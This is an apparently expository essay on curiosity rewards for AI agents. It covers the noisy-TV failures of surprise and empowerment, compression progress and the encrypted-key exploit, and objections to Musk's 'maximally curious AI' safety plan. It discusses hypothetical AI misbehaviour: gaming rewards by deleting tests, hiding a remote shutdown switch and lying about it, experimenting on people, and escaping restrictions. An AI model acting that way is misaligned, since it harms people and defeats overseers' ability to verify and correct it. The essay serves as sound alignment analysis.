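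The surprise calculation assumes a 50% chance that the alarm never rings. If it does ring, the chance is 50% that it rings at the first alarm observation, 25% at the second, and so on. The startup observation then carries 2 bits of surprisal in either mode. After that, play mode earns 1 bit for every colour, while the dark display earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the colours alone are worth about 4.7 bits.

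Play mode earns more reward even at the alarm. At the first alarm observation, the expected surprisal is 0.5 bits for an agent that inspected and 0.81 bits for one that didn't, because knowing the answer makes the alarm easier to predict. The playing agent therefore earns at least as much at every step, and every policy that maximizes discounted surprisal skips the inspection. This holds for all discount factors between 0 and 1, so giving future rewards more weight doesn't help. A better learner wouldn't help either, because these agents already predict as well as possible.

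Empowerment, an intrinsic reward that measures how strongly the agent's actions can influence a later observation, also fails on this machine. In play mode the agent's button always determines the digit, so an agent that maximizes long-run average or discounted empowerment keeps the display on and never learns whether the alarm will ring.

The researchers designed the machine so that the agent has to give up either the display or the answer. Like the television that Burda and colleagues put in their maze, it shows that the failure is possible but not that it is common. The error of one half is also a worst case. Under the assumed probabilities, the chance that the alarm will still ring after k silent observations is 1/(2ᵏ + 1), or about 0.1% after ten. An agent that trusts those probabilities loses little except time by skipping the inspection. The missing answer matters more to someone who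 needs a guarantee that holds no matter how late the alarm might ring.

### Three bits in stages or four at once

Rewards for changes of belief do better in the alarm example. Viteri and colleagues compare four of them, where q is the agent's probability of a world before an observation and p is its probability afterwards. The first is information gain. The other three sum, over all possible worlds, the squared change (p − q)², the absolute change |p − q|, and the Hellinger change (√p − √q)², respectively. An agent that maximizes any of the four inspects the machine, for any discount factor below 1.

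A second machine distinguishes between them. It holds four unknown bits, so there are 16 equally likely worlds. One startup action reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals three of them, one per step, and the agent never learns the fourth.

| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Squared change | 0.94 | 0.06 + 0.13 + 0.25 = 0.44 |
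| Absolute change | 1.88 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Hellinger change | 1.50 | 0.59 + 0.59 + 0.59 = 1.76 |

An agent that maximizes absolute or Hellinger change chooses the three bits. Under absolute change, learning everything at once raises the probability of the true world from 1/16 to 1 and lowers each of the other 15 from 1/16 to zero, for a total change of about 1.88. Learning a single bit eliminates half of the remaining worlds and doubles the probability of the rest, for a total change of 1, so learning three bits one at a time gives 3. Learning in stages gives more reward because the absolute change in one step can never exceed 2, however much the agent learns.

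Information gain has no such limit. The agent starts with 4 bits of uncertainty, and each stage removes one, leaving 1 at the end. The total gain is the starting uncertainty minus the final uncertainty, regardless of the number of stages. The expected squared change adds up in a similar way.

The preference for three bits holds for every discount factor from 0.9 to 1. With much heavier discounting it reverses, because the later stages count for less. Someone trying to learn the fourth bit from the agent's records would have to guess, so the deficiency is again one half.

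Absolute and Hellinger change come from the 2013 paper by Orseau and colleagues. Viteri and colleagues explain that their example doesn't contradict that paper's guarantee about predicting untried actions, because the guarantee covers only what the agent could still do from its current position, and after the startup choice no action can reveal the fourth bit. An agent can therefore predict the results of every action still available to it after giving up its best chance to learn.

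### When information gain selects the best evidence

Viteri and colleagues also prove that, when the reward is information gain, a policy that collects strictly better evidence than another earns strictly more reward. The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible worlds, that the agent gives each a probability above zero, that it has finitely many actions and observations, and that it adds up its information gain over unlimited time without discounting. Under the same conditions, if some policy collects evidence from which one can reproduce the records of every other policy, the policies that maximize information gain are exactly those with this property.

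"Strictly better" has the same meaning as on the alarm machine. The records of policy A must be enough to reproduce those of policy B to any desired accuracy, while the reverse fails. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. If A's records can reproduce B's, then B's records are in effect a blurred version of A's. Blurring can't add information, so A gains at least as much as B.
2. If both gained the same amount, the blurring would have lost nothing. Someone could then work backwards from B's records to A's, with an average error as small as they liked.
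3. A small average could still hide a large error in an unlikely world. But if the least likely world has probability a, an average error of ε allows an error of at most ε/a in any single world. With a at 1% and ε at 0.01%, for example, the error is at most 1% everywhere.
4. With finitely many worlds, a is above zero, so the error would shrink to nothing in every world. B's records could then reproduce A's after all, which contradicts the assumption that A's evidence was strictly better.
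5. A must therefore gain strictly more information than B.

The theorem holds however much noise the worlds contain, even if the agent can't find out for certain which world it is in. The same proof works for the squared change and for any other reward whose expected total is the growth of a continuous, strictly convex function of the agent's beliefs.

Sometimes no single policy is best. If a machine holds two unknown bits and lets the agent read only one, every choice leaves something unknown. If each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, reading either one gives the same information gain.

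The assumption about discounting matters because discounting can make an agent choose worse evidence, even when its reward for information is otherwise ideal. Suppose one mode reveals a single bit at the first step, and another reveals that bit and a second one together ten steps later. The slower mode collects strictly better evidence. But with a discount factor of 0.9, its two bits are worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.70, compared with 1 for the faster mode, so the agent would choose the single bit.

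The theorem also assumes exact beliefs about a known list of worlds, but practical methods such as VIME only approximate those beliefs. If a neural network gives the wrong probabilities, the agent can again count noise as information or miss something it could have learned. Poor learning may well explain why real agents fail when rewarded for information gain, but perfect learning would not fix the problem for surprise and count bonuses.

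### The tie in the infinite case

The alarm machine has infinitely many possible worlds, one for each delay and one in which the alarm never rings. The theorem fails here, though mildly. The agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty, one about whether the alarm will ring and, on average, one about when. The inspecting agent learns the first bit at once and the rest by listening. The playing agent learns everything by listening, but its average uncertainty also shrinks towards zero. Over unlimited time both gain 2 bits, so every policy, including those that never inspect, earns the same undiscounted information gain.

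The proof fails at its third step. Later alarms are less likely, without end, so there is no least likely world, and the average error can be small even when the error in some world is arbitrarily large. Any finite deadline or discount factor below 1 breaks the tie in favour of inspection, because the inspecting agent gets its information sooner.

Some infinite collections of worlds avoid the tie. The main condition is compactness, which roughly means that a sequence of worlds in the collection can't approach a world outside it. The alarm machine violates this condition because, as the delay grows, its worlds approach one outside the collection, in which the inspection indicates that the alarm will ring but it never does. If the collection included that world and the agent gave it some probability, listening could never distinguish it from the world in which the inspection correctly indicates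 that the alarm won't ring. Skipping the inspection would then permanently lose information.

Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that doesn't require finitely many worlds or compactness. It measures how well an agent's records could reproduce a long list of other possible records, and it rises with every strict improvement in the evidence. But no algorithm can compute this score in general. For a practical test, the researchers used a simplified version to plan three steps of exploration in 22 small sets of worlds, then measured how well the results could reproduce the hardest four-step history. The simplified score did better than squared change in 18 sets, tied in two and did worse in two. The researchers don't claim their score is better in general, because they designed the presentation and controls after looking at the cases, and an earlier benchmark had shown no advantage.

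### Costs that the agent's records leave out

The theorem ranks policies only by the evidence they collect. Suppose that on the machine with four bits, the action that reveals all of them also cuts power to the house next door. The agent's observations don't include the house, so the action still provides strictly better evidence than its alternative, and an agent that perfectly maximizes information gain chooses that action.

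If another action revealed the same four bits and left the power on, both actions would earn the same reward, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the harmless one. Seeing the damage wouldn't by itself change this, because information gain depends on how much the agent learns, not on whether anyone is harmed.

The theorem still holds when a designer restricts the agent to a chosen set of policies, and an agent maximizing information gain then gathers the best evidence available within that set. A designer could rule out every policy that harms someone and let the agent explore among the rest. But the designer would have to know in advance which policies are harmful, and the protection would come entirely from the restriction.

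## Compression progress and the secret-key objection

Schmidhuber's theory of compression progress is about agents with limited computing power, unlike the perfect agents in the last section. These agents receive reward for finding shorter descriptions of what they have already observed. A description can be shorter than the data when the data contain a pattern, as "a million zeros" is shorter than the zeros themselves. Television static has no such pattern, so watching it should earn no lasting reward. Critics of the theory, however, described a device that shows an agent encrypted data and then the key, which would earn the agent far more reward than any scientific discovery.

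### A reward for saved bits

In Schmidhuber's 2010 paper, the agent keeps its whole history h of observations, actions and rewards. It also has a compressor p, a program that predicts as much of the history as it can. The cost C(p, h) is the number of bits needed to write down the compressor itself and every correction to its predictions. The reward is the fall in this cost when the compressor improves:

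$$r^{i}_{t+1} = C(p_t,\,h_{\le t+1}) - C(p_{t+1},\,h_{\le t+1})$$

Compression progress is the number of bits the new compressor p_{t+1} saves over the old one, p_t, when both encode the same history. Suppose the history is a million bits long and repeats the same 1,000 random bits throughout. An agent that hasn't noticed the repetition stores all 1,000,000 bits. Once it notices, it needs 1,000 bits for the first block and perhaps 200 for the instruction to repeat it, so its reward is the 998,800 bits saved. Further repeats bring no more reward, because by then the old compressor predicts them too.

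An agent that stays in a dark room can compress its history almost completely from the start, so there is nothing left to save. Neither compressor can save anything on static. A large neural network could memorize the static and then appear to predict it, but storing a million random bits in the network takes about a million bits, which C includes.

In Schmidhuber's example, an agent finds red and blue boxes. Every red box contains a new, easily learned pattern, and every blue box contains white noise. The agent only has to learn to open the next unopened red box.

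The simplest version of C leaves out the compressor's running time. Schmidhuber also gives a version that includes it, in which halving the running time counts as much as saving one bit. He adds that in practical applications the compressor has to keep up with incoming data using a fixed number of computations per second. The secret-key objection depends on which of these rules applies.

### Science, songs and a joke

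Schmidhuber thinks this reward explains much of what people do when they aren't pursuing anything else. Newton's law of gravity is a short program that compresses many observations of falling apples. Einstein's theory saved further bits by explaining deviations from Newton's predictions. Listeners avoid both a song they have just heard twenty times and one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality. They prefer music with a regularity they are about to recognize.

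He analyses a joke in the same way. The joke is that organisms are driven by the "Four Big F's": feeding, fighting, fleeing, mating. The last word breaks the pattern, so the reader at first needs extra bits to encode it. Once the reader sees how it fits what they already know, they need fewer bits, and he equates the fun with that reduction.

His earlier paper, *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), distinguishes beauty from interest. An observer finds something beautiful if they can describe it in few bits, as with a face close to the average of the faces they know. They find it interesting only while they are still learning to describe it in fewer bits.

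These are interpretations after the fact, and Schmidhuber doesn't measure how well anyone's brain compresses a song. The New Atlantis (2009), reporting from his talk on the theory, objected that people who admire a Jackson Pollock painting admire the painting, not some simple equation that might underlie it.

Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, raises a different difficulty. In Schmidhuber's account, a viewer looks over a sculpture in whatever order yields the most progress, but people are bad at waiting for larger rewards. They value a reward r that is t steps away at closer to r/(1+t) than to the exponential rγᵗ of standard theory. If such a person is offered 6 now or 10 one step later, they value the options at 6 and 5 and take the 6. If asked ten steps in advance, they value the same options at 0.55 and 0.83 and plan to wait. Looks suggests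 that people therefore prefer works that limit how fast they can take in the reward, though he offers no experiment on this.

Schmidhuber predicts that some curious machines "will become scientists, artists, or comedians". He accepts that curiosity can "kill the cat", meaning that it can harm the agent and its other rewards, but sets the problem aside by assuming that the environment is benign enough. He never claims in the 2010 paper that a curious machine would take a special interest in living things or look after people. His formula would reward a machine for studying people as long as they kept producing patterns it could learn, but the formula has no term for their well-being.

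### A gigabyte of encrypted zeros

The talk took place in October 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, recalls a much stronger claim than the paper's, that compression gain would be the best and most moral goal to give an AI. The New Atlantis's report of the talk mentions art, science and music but no moral claim.

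By his own account, Yudkowsky objected in the question period that an AI with this goal would instead build devices that encrypt regular streams of ones and zeros with a random secret key and then reveal the key.

A good cipher turns any data into what looks like coin flips to anyone without the key. Suppose the device picks a random 256-bit key, encrypts a gigabyte of zeros with it, and shows the agent the result. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, so a computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all. The agent therefore has to store the file as it is, which takes 8 billion bits.

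Then the device shows the key. The agent can now replace the file with an instruction to encrypt a gigabyte of zeros. If a program for the cipher and the instruction together take 10,000 bits, the calculation is as follows:

$$8{,}000{,}000{,}256 - 10{,}256 = 7{,}999{,}990{,}000$$

The 256 bits on each side are the key, which the agent has to store either way. For comparison, finding a law of nature that saved 10 bits on each of a million measurements would earn the agent 10 million bits of reward, or 800 times less.

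Probably nothing could earn the agent much more reward than this device. If each bit of raw data takes one bit to store, an agent can't save more bits than it has taken in, and the device lets it save nearly all of them. Ordinary observations earn less because some of their content is noise and some is already predictable. The unreadable file also doesn't reduce the agent's reward when it arrives, since the formula adds its 8 billion bits to both compressors' totals.

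### If the agent could search for the key

Looks published a closely related objection, which he credits to Steve Rayhawk. It uses a pseudorandom number generator, a program that expands a seed of n bits into a sequence of 2ⁿ bits that looks random. The agent first stores the sequence, then gets access to the seed and needs to store only about n bits. Looks was testing the theory as an account of human interests, and he remarks that most people would find this kind of progress very uninteresting.

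He also works out that the trick fails if running time is ignored. A compressor can then describe the encrypted file without the key. It stores the first few hundred bits, tries every key until one reproduces them, and uses that key to generate the rest. This description is already short, so learning the key doesn't make it shorter.

If the compressor pays for time at Schmidhuber's rate, there is a small reward left. For the generator, Looks puts it at no more than about log n bits. Yudkowsky's device does somewhat better because its key is long compared with what the file's size would require. The search needs about 256 bits of the file to recognize the right key. It runs for roughly 2²⁶⁴ steps, if testing one key takes 2⁸ steps, and is charged 264 bits for the time. With the key in hand, the agent pays 256 bits for the key and about 33 for the time it takes to write out 8 billion bits.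 Leaving out the cipher program, which both descriptions need, the reward is

$$(256 + 264) - (256 + 33) = 231 \text{ bits}$$

instead of 8 billion.

But the search is possible only in principle. An agent that has to compress data as it arrives can't spend 10⁵¹ years on one file, so the full reward remains. The theory was meant for agents with such limits, as Looks points out.

The secret-key trap differs from the alarm machine of Viteri and colleagues, where a reward for surprise misled even an agent that reasoned perfectly. A perfect reasoner would gain nothing from the secret key, because it could work out the key from the file. The trap works on an agent that is clever enough to use a key but can't break the cipher. If the cipher is sound, no realistic increase in computing power would let such an agent break it.

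### The second file

Most curiosity rewards fade as a source becomes familiar. When the device shows its second file, the agent already expects a key to follow. Whether the second key still produces a reward depends on whether the compressor can use later observations to describe earlier ones.

Suppose the compressor can only predict forwards. Expecting a key doesn't help it predict the file, because the file comes first. The old compressor has to store the second file in full, while the new one has the second key built in and can generate the file from it. The agent earns another 8 billion bits for this file and the same for each later one.

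Now suppose that the compressor can also look back. After the first file, it contains the rule that each file can be decoded with the key that follows it. The formula applies the old compressor to a history that already includes the second key, so the rule works for both the old and new compressors. The reward is zero because both compress the history equally well.

| Event | Reward if the compressor only predicts forwards | Reward if it can also look back |
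|---|---|---|
| First file | 0 | 0 |
| First key | about 8 billion bits | about 8 billion bits |
| Second file | 0 | 0 |
| Second key | about 8 billion bits | about 0 |

Schmidhuber's writings support both readings. One measure in the 2010 paper scores predictions of each event based on earlier parts of the history, which gives the middle column. *Driven by Compression Progress*, however, describes a network that learns to "predict or postdict" some of the data from the rest, which gives the right-hand column.

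Looking back is therefore a partial defence, and it follows from Schmidhuber's insistence that both compressors be tested on the same history. The device could still use a different cipher each time or hide the key in a new place. The old compressor wouldn't contain the new rule, so the agent would again save a gigabyte by adding the few thousand bits needed to describe the scheme. A compressor might learn a general rule for a whole family of schemes, and the agent would then need another family to repeat the gain.

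Schmidhuber expects curiosity rewards to become negligible once there is nothing new left to learn, while rewards such as food continue. A device that keeps producing fresh patterns would stop curiosity rewards from fading. It would in effect manufacture his red boxes, so an agent that owned it would not need to look for them.

### Whether it matters who built the device

The agent could know everything about the device except the key. If the agent had picked the key, the key would be in its history, which includes its own actions. The compressor could then use the key from the start, so the key would not improve compression later. The device therefore has to draw the key at random and keep it hidden, as it does in Yudkowsky's version.

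Orseau's argument about the delusion box, as worded, doesn't cover the hidden key, because the agent adds something whose output it doesn't know. But the agent learns nothing about the world beyond 256 random bits. Under a reward for information gain, a perfect reasoner would receive at most 256 bits from each file and key together, and nothing if it already knew that the device picked keys at random. Compression progress gives a reward of 8 billion bits for the same event because it measures how much shorter the agent's records become.

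For a compressor that can look back, it does matter that the agent is the builder. The builder knows the cipher and the rule in advance, so even the first key might earn no reward.

Here the agent sees what is on the display, and its description of the history really does get shorter. The delusion box, by contrast, involved tampering with observations.

The device is a thought experiment, and no trained agent is known to have built one or sought one out. Existing curious agents would have trouble benefiting from it. They use only part of their history, so the file might be gone before the key appeared. An ordinary neural network would also be very unlikely to learn how a modern cipher works from a few examples, and Schmidhuber expects an agent to give up on patterns that its predictor can't detect. An agent that kept complete records and could write and run its own programs would have neither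 limitation.

### Judging by past progress

In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) revised the 2010 paper's definition of interestingness. They define it as the compression progress an agent can expect in the future, since an agent can't practically study everything and then see what it has learned.

They ask what an agent can predict from past progress alone. Imagine that it tries more and more complex models of some data. The last model that brought a real saving had a complexity of m bits, and the agent has since gone up to t bits without another. If all strings of a given length are equally likely, the chance of any further saving is roughly

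$$2^{-(t-m)}$$

apart from a correction that depends on the length of the data. Each additional bit without progress halves the chance. If short programs generate the data, the chance falls at the same rate but starts out higher. Under a third assumption, which also penalizes data that take long to compute, it is practically zero from the start. Herrmann and Schmidhuber call this partly an artefact of the enormous running times in their theory.

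An agent that followed this rule would probably abandon an encrypted file, because it would make no progress on the file until the key appeared. That would protect an agent that knew nothing about the device. But Herrmann and Schmidhuber also expect a mature agent to learn which kinds of data tend to become compressible with further study. After receiving a few keys, it would have learned that the device's files always become compressible.

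Their definition also makes the key itself highly interesting. They distinguish observations that are random given what the agent knows, observations that are compressible by themselves, and observations that allow a shorter description of something older. They write that the last kind is "precisely what we mean" by interesting in context. The key is of this kind because its 256 random bits let the agent compress a gigabyte of older data.

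### Weighting what is worth compressing

Looks proposes to repair the theory by weighting progress according to the type of data, with no weight for a pseudorandom sequence and some for books or pictures of human faces. He thinks people already work this way, since they care about faces and personal relations before they know whether there is anything to compress. He admits that the repaired theory is less elegant.

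The weighting might not stop the device either, because the device could encrypt a library instead of zeros. The file would look random until the key appeared, and the agent could then describe it by pointing to the copies of the books it already had. Basing the weight on how the data look before decoding would remove the reward for this trick, but also for deciphering a lost script that looks like noise to the agent. If the weight depends on the decoded data instead, the trick is rewarded again. To reward only the lost script, a designer would have to specify why reading it is worth more than decrypting a library the agent already has, which can't be determined from the number of bits saved.

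## The proposal to make AI safe by making it maximally curious

A reward for compression progress gives an AI no preference for people over other sources of patterns. Elon Musk argues that a curious AI would prefer people anyway, because they are more interesting than nearly everything else in the universe. Since 2023, when he launched xAI, the company that makes the language model Grok, he has called curiosity his best idea for AI safety. According to Yudkowsky, Schmidhuber once made a similar claim for compression progress.

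### Musk's argument

Musk gave his fullest version in February 2026, in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Elon Musk*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will become vastly more intelligent than people, and people won't be able to control it.
2. What happens to people will therefore depend on the AI's values.
3. xAI wants Grok to have the goal of understanding the universe.
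4. To understand the universe, a mind has to be curious, and it has to exist.
5. An AI with this goal would want intelligence to last, to grow and to take many forms.
6. It would also want to know what becomes of humanity, which is far more interesting than rocks. Musk loves Mars but calls it boring compared with Earth.
7. Eliminating humanity would free only enough resources for a few more robots or solar cells, and the AI would never see how humanity might have developed.
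8. An AI that kept to its goal would therefore preserve humanity and help it expand.

When Patel asked why Grok would care about human consciousness, Musk answered that "these things are only probabilities, they're not certainties", but he thinks trying to give an AI this goal is better than not trying. The concession mostly concerns step 3, because Musk accepts that Grok may not adhere to its mission. He is much surer of step 8, because he thinks an AI that didn't want to see how humanity develops would not be trying to understand the universe.

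In step 4, curiosity is only a means to understanding. A forum post against the proposal, *maximal curiousity is not useful*, distinguishes two reasons for wanting the truth. Most people want it because it helps them do something else, while a child who loves dinosaurs wants to know about them whether or not it helps with anything else. Musk told Patel that the goal is understanding, but elsewhere he asks for maximal curiosity. An AI could pursue either one at the expense of the other.

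### From the launch of xAI to late 2026

At the launch in July 2023, Musk said that an AI should be "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking" and that this was better than programming morality into it. He argued that anyone who programs morality has to decide whose morality to use, and that an AI that has learned good behavior has also learned its opposite, so it might flip from one to the other. Scott Alexander quotes Musk at length in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a critical post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

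Alexander sympathizes with the first reason but finds little evidence for the second. OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard to oppose Nazism, and he has never seen it flip and start praising Hitler. If such flips did happen, a curious AI could also flip and come to prefer moon dust to cities.

Musk has since kept the idea and added to it. Around January 2026, he wrote on X that Grok's goals were curiosity about the deeper truth and appreciation of beauty, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Breaks His Silence on the Terminator Style Threats*. The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won't save humanity* describes a video from early 2026 in which he said that "maximally curious AI is the safest AI". In July 2026, he told The Economist that an AI should care about people and want them to prosper, according to Cockatoo's transcript. He still considered truth-seeking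 and curiosity most important for safety, and expected an AI with both to foster humanity.

By September he was stressing the danger more. "The danger of AI is very significant at this point," he said on a podcast, as Legum (2026) reports in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reports in *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt* that he expected sufficiently advanced models to be able to escape their restrictions. He proposed that the leading companies test one another's models before release.

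He returned to curiosity in an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, which aired on 20 October. In Huxiu's edited Chinese translation, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), Musk names truth-seeking and curiosity as the most important principle for making AI safe. He expects a curious system to treat human civilization as a valuable sample of evolution. He also repeats the proposal that rivals get access to a model a week before release to test it. If they could design a nuclear weapon with it, the developer would have to delay the release and fix the problem.

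Tests by rivals could catch a dangerous ability whatever the AI's goals, at least while people can still understand what it does. So by October 2026 Musk was recommending a safeguard that might work even if his argument about curiosity is wrong. He doesn't expect either curiosity or testing to keep people in charge, and when Isaacson raised the subject he joked, "I hope AI is nice to us," according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says 'people will find ways to be happy'*.

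### More interesting than what?

Step 6 compares humanity with rocks. Patel asked whether people are the most interesting thing that an AI could make from the same atoms. Musk replied that more robots would teach the AI little, since they would all be identical. Patel pointed out that an AI could build a million different kinds of robot. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, makes the same point in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. He adds that Musk has to think about what an AI would do to maximize its goal, instead of comparing humanity only with trivial alternatives.

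The disagreement fits in one line. Let R be the resources that humanity uses, and L the amount an AI expects to learn from using them in a given way. An AI that maximizes what it learns leaves humanity alone only if

$$L_{\text{humanity}}(R)\;\ge\;L_u(R)\quad\text{for every other use } u$$

Musk compares humanity with two other uses of the planet, lifeless rock and identical robots. Suppose the AI expects to learn 1 unit from rock, 100 from humanity and 1,000 from a planet of newly designed minds. The AI would then use the planet for the new minds, even though it expects to learn more from humanity than from rock.

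Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that humanity would lose. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that an artificial superintelligence that valued truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, free people are not an efficient way to produce truths. They don't calculate this, and nobody knows how to. But Musk has the heavier burden of proof, because humanity is in trouble if it loses to even one alternative.

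His best reply is that R is small. Elsewhere in the interview he notes that Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's energy. An AI that used the rest could run two billion experiments on the scale of Earth. Using Earth for one more might teach it almost nothing, while humanity is the only one of its kind. This argument is serious if the AI has already spread through the solar system, but weaker if it has only just overtaken people, because Earth is then nearly all it has to work with. The argument also gives the AI no reason to help humanity expand, which step 8 requires. Patel suggested that people might stay on Earth while the robots got their own star systems.

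The proposal also depends on humanity remaining interesting to the AI. Alexander observes that scientists have sometimes built colonies of extremely happy rats to see what would happen, then gone back to other kinds of experiment once they found out. He expects a curious AI to learn what it can from flourishing people and then turn to something else.

The fixes for the noisy-TV problem make this objection harder to answer. Rewards for information gain and learning progress fade for static, but they would also fade for people once the AI could predict them as well as it ever would. A reward for prediction error might never fade for people, who may always be somewhat unpredictable, but it doesn't fade for static either. Musk needs a reward that fades for static but not for people. One could reply that people keep inventing things, so the AI would always have something new to learn from them.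 Even then, the proposal would work only if the AI learned more from human inventions than from anything it could build itself.

### Understanding by simplifying

An AI could also understand the universe better by making it simpler. Musk says a curious AI would want to know where humanity is going. Mowshowitz replies that this is easiest to know if humanity is going nowhere. Alexander imagines an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system and empties the solar system to be certain.

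Whether this is a danger depends on which of Musk's two goals the AI has. If it is rewarded for learning, as with information gain, emptying the solar system would be a bad move, because it would destroy nearly everything the AI could still learn about. If it is instead rewarded at every step for how well it currently understands its surroundings, an empty solar system would earn it the highest possible reward forever. Ring and Orseau's agent that was rewarded for correct predictions did something similar when it used the delusion box to show itself easy things to predict.

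So curiosity is safer than understanding in one respect, because it gives the AI a reason to keep complicated things around, at least until it has studied them.

### Watching people and caring for them

Even an AI that found people endlessly interesting might not treat them well. Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies usually fare badly. An AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness. It might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or dissect a few thousand people and then study simulations instead.

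These examples are less far-fetched than they sound, because curiosity favours experiments over observation. Suppose that the lonely people in a town are often ill. An AI gives equal probability to two explanations, that loneliness makes people ill and that illness makes them lonely, and both predict exactly the same records. However long the AI watches the town, it gains 0 bits of information about which explanation is right. If it isolates some people at random and compares their health with everyone else's, it can gain up to 1 bit. Human researchers also know that the experiment would tell them more, but they don't isolate people for years because they care about things other than the answer.

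Musk often compares humanity's future to the current situation of chimpanzees. When Patel remarked that people try to understand the universe without expanding chimpanzees' territory, Musk replied that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but set up protected zones for them instead. In the Isaacson interview, he said that a superintelligence would probably leave people alone in the same way. But the people who set up reserves mostly wanted to protect the animals, and researchers who were merely curious about chimpanzees have kept them in laboratories. The comparison therefore supports the claim that a powerful species can be kind to a weaker one, but it does not show that curiosity makes it kind.

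One reply is that some kinds of curiosity give an observer a reason not to interfere. A biologist who wants to know how chimpanzees live in the wild avoids feeding them, since fed chimpanzees behave differently. Step 6 is about this kind of curiosity. An AI that wanted to see how human history turns out by itself would have a reason not to take it over, but it would have the same reason not to stop a plague. One undisturbed population might also be enough for it, which would leave the others available for experiments.

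Patel also doubted that truth-seeking makes anyone good. He said that Soviet and Nazi physicists discovered new physics, but nobody would want them to become more powerful for that reason. Musk replied that scientists who can't escape a system will do their physics within it. Mowshowitz thinks this supports Patel's point, since the regimes were content for the scientists to care about launching rockets without caring where they landed. Musk's answer may excuse the scientists, but it doesn't explain why a talent for physics would make an AI care about the people its work might harm.

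### Giving an AI the goal

Alexander's other main objection is to step 3. Training rewards an AI for what it does, and many different goals can lead it to do the same things. Suppose that xAI rewards a model whenever it seems curious, and the model discovers Mayan cities and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. It may have learned to be curious in the way xAI wanted. Or it may have learned to be curious only about things that already exist, and might then forbid people to have children because they would make the world more complicated. Or it may have learned to seek complexity, and random noise is more complex than people by some measures.

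Alexander guessed that, for most formal definitions of curiosity, something boring would satisfy the definition better than anything people find interesting. He cites no experiments, but he was largely right about the definitions that researchers have tried. If curiosity is defined as prediction error, the boring thing is static, and if it is defined as compression progress, the boring thing is a file of encrypted zeros. Information gain is the main exception, because a perfect reasoner gains no information from static or encrypted zeros once it knows how they work.

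Yudkowsky and Soares write that nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI, and they cite Grok as an example. In 2025 Grok had an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. It called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk said that changing its instructions had not worked and that the problem was in the underlying model. He admitted that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated".

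This episode involved a written instruction rather than a curiosity reward, so it is only loosely related to the noisy TV. It is also weak evidence about superintelligence, even by the standards of Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that how a company trains an AI today has little bearing on what the AI would pursue once it became far more capable. It does support the smaller claim that xAI wrote a short instruction about telling the truth and failed to foresee what its model would do with it.

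Musk doesn't mention a curiosity reward for Grok in any of these interviews. When Patel asked how xAI would keep Grok truth-seeking, Musk said that Grok should say what is correct, starting from axioms that are close to true and don't contradict one another. When Patel asked for a technical approach, Musk described "debuggers" that would trace a mistake or a deception to the part of the network and the stage of training it came from. Patel said that most of the computing power in current training goes into problems whose answers a program can check. The reward for solving such problems is extrinsic. xAI could still be using a curiosity reward that Musk hasn't mentioned, but until the company describes one, outsiders can't work out what a maximally curious Grok would be maximizing or check it for the noisy-television problem.

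### "You can't fool physics"

Patel raised the problem of reward gaming with Musk. A model can earn its reward by deleting the tests that would have shown its program was faulty. A future model might design a rocket engine that no person could evaluate, and lie about it to earn its reward. Musk answered that reality is the best verifier. He said that physics is the one thing an AI can't fool, and that companies will in future train AI by testing its designs and theories against the physical world.

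He is right that this would prevent some kinds of gaming. An engine that explodes on the test stand doesn't work, whatever its designer says, and an AI with false beliefs about combustion will build bad engines. A physical test is also much harder to delete than a test in software.

But the agent watching television in Burda and colleagues' maze earned its reward without faking anything. The channels really were random, the agent saw them accurately, and its prediction errors were as large as the reward indicated. The problem was that the researchers wanted the agent to explore the maze but rewarded it for being wrong about the next image. The two curious players in Pong didn't cheat either, since they reached the emulator's limit by keeping the ball in play. A check against reality can establish that an agent did what the reward measures, but not that the designer chose the right thing to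 measure.

Patel also argued that an AI could respect the laws of physics and still lie to people about what it had built. Suppose it designs an engine with excellent thrust and adds a hidden switch for shutting it down remotely. If the test measures only thrust, the engine passes and the AI gets its full reward. Musk replied that people fool one another all the time, which is true but doesn't reduce the risk from the hidden switch.

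### Curiosity as one value among several

The best reply to most of these objections is that curiosity need not be the AI's only value. Alexander himself calls understanding the universe an admirable goal, as long as it isn't the whole plan. A curious AI that also cared about people would have a reason not to isolate them to gain 1 bit of information.

Musk has been moving in this direction. He added beauty to Grok's goals, then concern for people. In an interview with the magazine Tablet on 1 December 2026, he said AI should also have the American values of freedom of thought and action, according to Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026). In the same interview, he gave a reason to keep people regardless of how interesting they are, saying they are resilient in Earth's environment and could serve as a safeguard if digital systems turned out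 to be fragile, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026) reports.

With these additions, however, safety depends mostly on the other values. They also bring back the question of whose morality to use, which relying on curiosity was supposed to avoid. Musk acknowledged in the December interview that the values he wants to build in are not shared worldwide.

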